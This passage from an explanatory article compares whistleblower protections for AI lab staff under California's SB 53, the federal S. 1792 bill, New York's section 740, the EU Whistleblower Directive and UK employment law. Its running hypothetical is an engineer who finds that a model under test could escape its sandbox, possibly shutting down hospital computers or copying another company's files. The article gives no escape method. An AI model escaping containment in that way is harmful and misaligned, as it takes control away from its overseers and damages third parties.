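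The state's fines for retaliation are small. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $10,000 fine is proportionally the same as a $1 fine for a household that earns $50,000 a year. The damages an employee could claim are a bigger risk to a lab.

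The San Francisco Public Press also criticised SB 53 for not mentioning equity, which OpenAI had threatened to take from departing staff. But the law forbids any contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. A term that cancelled an employee's vested units for writing to the attorney general would seem to break that rule, while one that cancelled them for criticising the company in a newspaper probably would not. The definition of a covered employee also does not mention people who have already left.

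### The late narrowing of the law

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Legislators replaced that wording between 2 and 5 September 2025, less than a month before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill. When the San Francisco Public Press asked the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, why the wording changed, he said he couldn't recall the details. The Legislature doesn't publish who proposes such changes.

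Critics mainly object that the change leaves some people unprotected. The governor's own expert panel had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrowing "concerning". Federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors too, including when they report hazards that break no rule. Under the change, people who witness the same dangerous test may not have the same protection if they report it.

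Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He argued that if too many people qualified, more of them would use the protection unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate concern about trade secrets. LawAI adds that staff responsible for safety incidents are probably best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed.

The Hamburg experiment gives Gandhi's worry some support, because protection there led to many more false reports. But most of those came from people trying to save their jobs. Job title is a poor way to screen them out, because a safety researcher who expects dismissal has the same motive as a contractor in that position. The requirement to have reasonable cause already filters out baseless claims, whoever makes them. The trade-secret argument is also weaker than it sounds, because the protected reports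 go to officials and managers, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law.

A stronger defence of the narrow law is that it gave staff at California's labs more than a broad one that never took effect. Wiener's previous AI bill would have protected nearly everyone who worked on AI models, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after intense opposition from industry. Luskin (2025) thought the narrow law missed the mark but credited it with a secure reporting channel and a duty to tell employees their rights.

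Outsiders can't yet see how much staff have used the law. Apart from any lawsuits, the main public evidence will be a yearly summary from the attorney general, due from 1 January 2027, with anonymised totals of the reports his office has reviewed. The summary won't include reports that stayed inside a lab. A total of zero would be as hard to interpret as a hotline that gets no reports, especially if staff doubt the attorney general can help.

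### The federal bill and its wording

No US federal law specifically protects AI company staff. The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, a bill before Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Grassley's office cited restrictive exit and confidentiality agreements as a reason for the bill, and said that 22 groups had written to the responsible committee in support. The office of Senator Coons (2025), the leading Democratic sponsor, stressed that companies know much more about the risks of their products than regulators do.

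The bill protects reports of "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations." A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire an advanced AI system. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI board members about foreign spies would probably count as a report of one. A violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

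The danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of people. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the same phrase for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. The engineer could therefore report an escape that might shut down one hospital's computers. Such a report would be hard to fit within SB 53.

However, the bill's wording protects people who report a *failure to respond* to a danger, and on the day the engineer finds the weakness, nobody has had a chance to respond. Suppose she emails her manager that the model could break out, and he dismisses her the same afternoon. The lab could argue that she reported a danger, not a failure to respond to one. Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting employees who disclose such dangers, and a court might read it that way. Until a court does, she would be safer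 writing that the lab is continuing the tests without fixing the weakness.

She could tell a manager, anyone at the company with authority to act, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or a member of Congress. Like SB 53, the bill offers no protection for going to the press.

### Whether the federal bill covers contractors

S. 1792's definition of a covered individual includes current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues mistakenly write that a later version of the proposal, an amendment to the annual defence bill, improves on S. 1792 by adding contractors.

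Protection is less clear for an engineer employed by an outside testing firm. The bill defines her employer as whoever pays her for her work, which is the firm, not the lab. She would be protected if the firm dismissed her for reporting to a regulator. But if the lab retaliated by cancelling the firm's contract, she would have no obvious claim against the lab under the bill. The firm might lose its income because she reported, and would then have good reason to discourage other employees from reporting.

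### Remedies under the federal bill

An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor. If it made no final decision within 180 days, she could go to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An engineer who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would have lost $600,000 in pay and could recover $1.2 million in back pay. The text doesn't specify whether lost equity counts as back pay, and for many AI staff the equity would matter more than the salary.

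Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or to force the employee into private arbitration first. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one therefore could not stop a former employee from reporting a danger to Congress, though it could still restrict what she told a newspaper.

The bill gives employees up to six years to sue in some cases, but they must first complain to the Department of Labor. Those complaints follow the procedures of the aviation whistleblower law, which set a 90-day deadline. Many early Sarbanes-Oxley claims failed because they missed that law's own 90-day deadline, which Congress later doubled. The department's investigators have seldom ruled for employees in Sarbanes-Oxley cases.

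### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these proposals by the start of December. In June, Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

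The defence bill was also unfinished at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add chip export limits to it, which would compete with the whistleblower amendment for space. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which needn't harm the proposal, since half of its original sponsors are Democrats.

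The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, could affect the engineer in a different way. It would set national rules for the most advanced models, including independent audits and incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a longer draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), that draft would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models, for a period of three years, but kept generally applicable state laws. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the draft also included whistleblower protections.

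Trahan's office has said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If that displaced SB 53 without adding a federal protection, a Californian engineer would be left with the state's general whistleblower law, which covers only legal violations. She would also have fewer violations to report, because SB 53's duties on companies would be gone. An engineer in New York would lose less, because her protection comes from a general law that predates the AI rules.

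By November, Trahan was reworking the bill so that federal law would set a minimum, overriding only state laws that were less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she might go ahead without him. The new approach could still cause disputes over whistleblowing, where one law may cover more people while another offers better remedies, making it unclear which is stricter.

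### New York's general law

New York's RAISE Act places safety and transparency duties on the largest AI developers from 1 January 2027. It relies on section 740 of the state's labour law to protect people who speak up, rather than creating special protection for AI staff.

Section 740 covers current and former employees and individual contractors in any industry. They can report an activity they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that danger to a single person can be enough. The engineer could report the test itself without estimating casualties or waiting for the lab to mishandle her warning. The law also protects employees who refuse to take part in such an activity, so she could decline to run the test.

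She would generally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent and serious. If the lab retaliated, she could seek reinstatement, lost pay and, for wilful retaliation, punitive damages.

The phrase "public health or safety" limits what is covered. An escaped model that copied another company's files would cause harm without endangering anyone's health. S. 1792 would cover more in such a case because it also includes national security.

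In 2026 New York's attorney general publicly called on AI insiders to come forward. Like OSHA's press releases, the call might prompt reports from people who don't know anyone wants to hear from them, but it gives them no protection beyond section 740.

### The EU's rules depend on a breach

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the makers of general-purpose models, opened an online tool for such reports in November 2025. The tool was therefore open for a little over eight months before the Directive protected people for reporting a breach of the AI Act as such.

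The Directive covers more people than SB 53. It protects contractors, job applicants, former staff, and relatives who might face retaliation at work because of the report. LawAI considers it a weakness that SB 53 does not protect relatives in the same way, since couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

An employee also has less to prove. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had other grounds for its action. She doesn't have to show that the report contributed to it. She can go public in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or an earlier report didn't lead to proper action.

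But her report has to concern a breach, or a reasonable suspicion that one has happened or is very likely to. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so she could report that the lab was failing to do this. The lab could answer that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release, and the model she is testing may be one of these. Her case would be much stronger if the lab had already released the model or an earlier version of it.

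### Britain and section 43J

Britain has no whistleblower law specific to AI either. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information shows, among other things, that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. This applies even if no one has broken a law and only one person is in danger.

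The word "likely" could be an obstacle. In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), a dispute about a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal took it to mean more probable than not. If a tribunal applied that reading here, an engineer who saw a one-in-ten chance of an escape might have trouble qualifying for protection. Her lawyer could reply that a real chance of harm already puts people in danger, even if the harm is improbable.

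The simplest way for a UK worker to be protected is to tell her employer. She can also be protected if she goes to a regulator on an official list about a matter within its remit or, in narrower circumstances, to others, including the press. A tribunal treats a dismissal as unfair if the disclosure was the main reason for it, and compensation is uncapped. Proving that the disclosure was the main reason is harder than proving it was a contributing factor. Most genuinely self-employed contractors have no protection, but many agency workers do.

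Section 43J of the Act makes any agreement between a worker and an employer, including an employment contract or exit agreement, void to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. At Google DeepMind, it would let an engineer report the sandbox to the right regulator despite the lifetime ban on criticism. The rest of the clause could still stand, and section 43J would not protect criticism that doesn't meet the legal test, such as a general objection to a company policy.

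### The same warning in five places

The table shows where the engineer would stand if she worked in each place. S. 1792 is still only a bill.

| | Does it cover her? | What she needs to report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if safety incidents are part of her job; contractors no | An escape could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage | Managers, covered colleagues who can act, attorney general, federal authority | Early court order, damages, legal fees |
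| US, S. 1792 (not law) | Yes; contractors too | The lab is not responding properly to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay |
| New York, section 740 | Yes; individual contractors too | The test poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisor first in most cases, then a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
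| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Yes; contractors too | The lab is breaching the AI Act, or very likely will | Company channel, authorities including the AI Office, sometimes the public | Set by national law; employer must disprove retaliation |
| UK, Employment Rights Act | Yes; most self-employed contractors no | The test is likely to endanger someone's health or safety | Employer, listed regulators, others under stricter conditions | Uncapped compensation |

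Two engineers on the same test, one in San Francisco and one in London, could send their managers the same message and have different rights. The London engineer could be protected for reporting a danger to one person, while the San Francisco engineer would need to report a possible catastrophe or a breach of the lab's framework.

An engineer could satisfy most of these laws with one careful report, provided she believed all of it. The report would describe the weakness in the sandbox, explain how an escape could hurt people and on what scale, identify the promise in the lab's framework that the test breaks, and state that managers know and are carrying on. A lawyer might write that, but an engineer who has just found the problem is more likely to type "I think the sandbox might leak" into a team chat. If the lab dismissed her for that message, she would have to argue under any of these laws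 about what she had meant.
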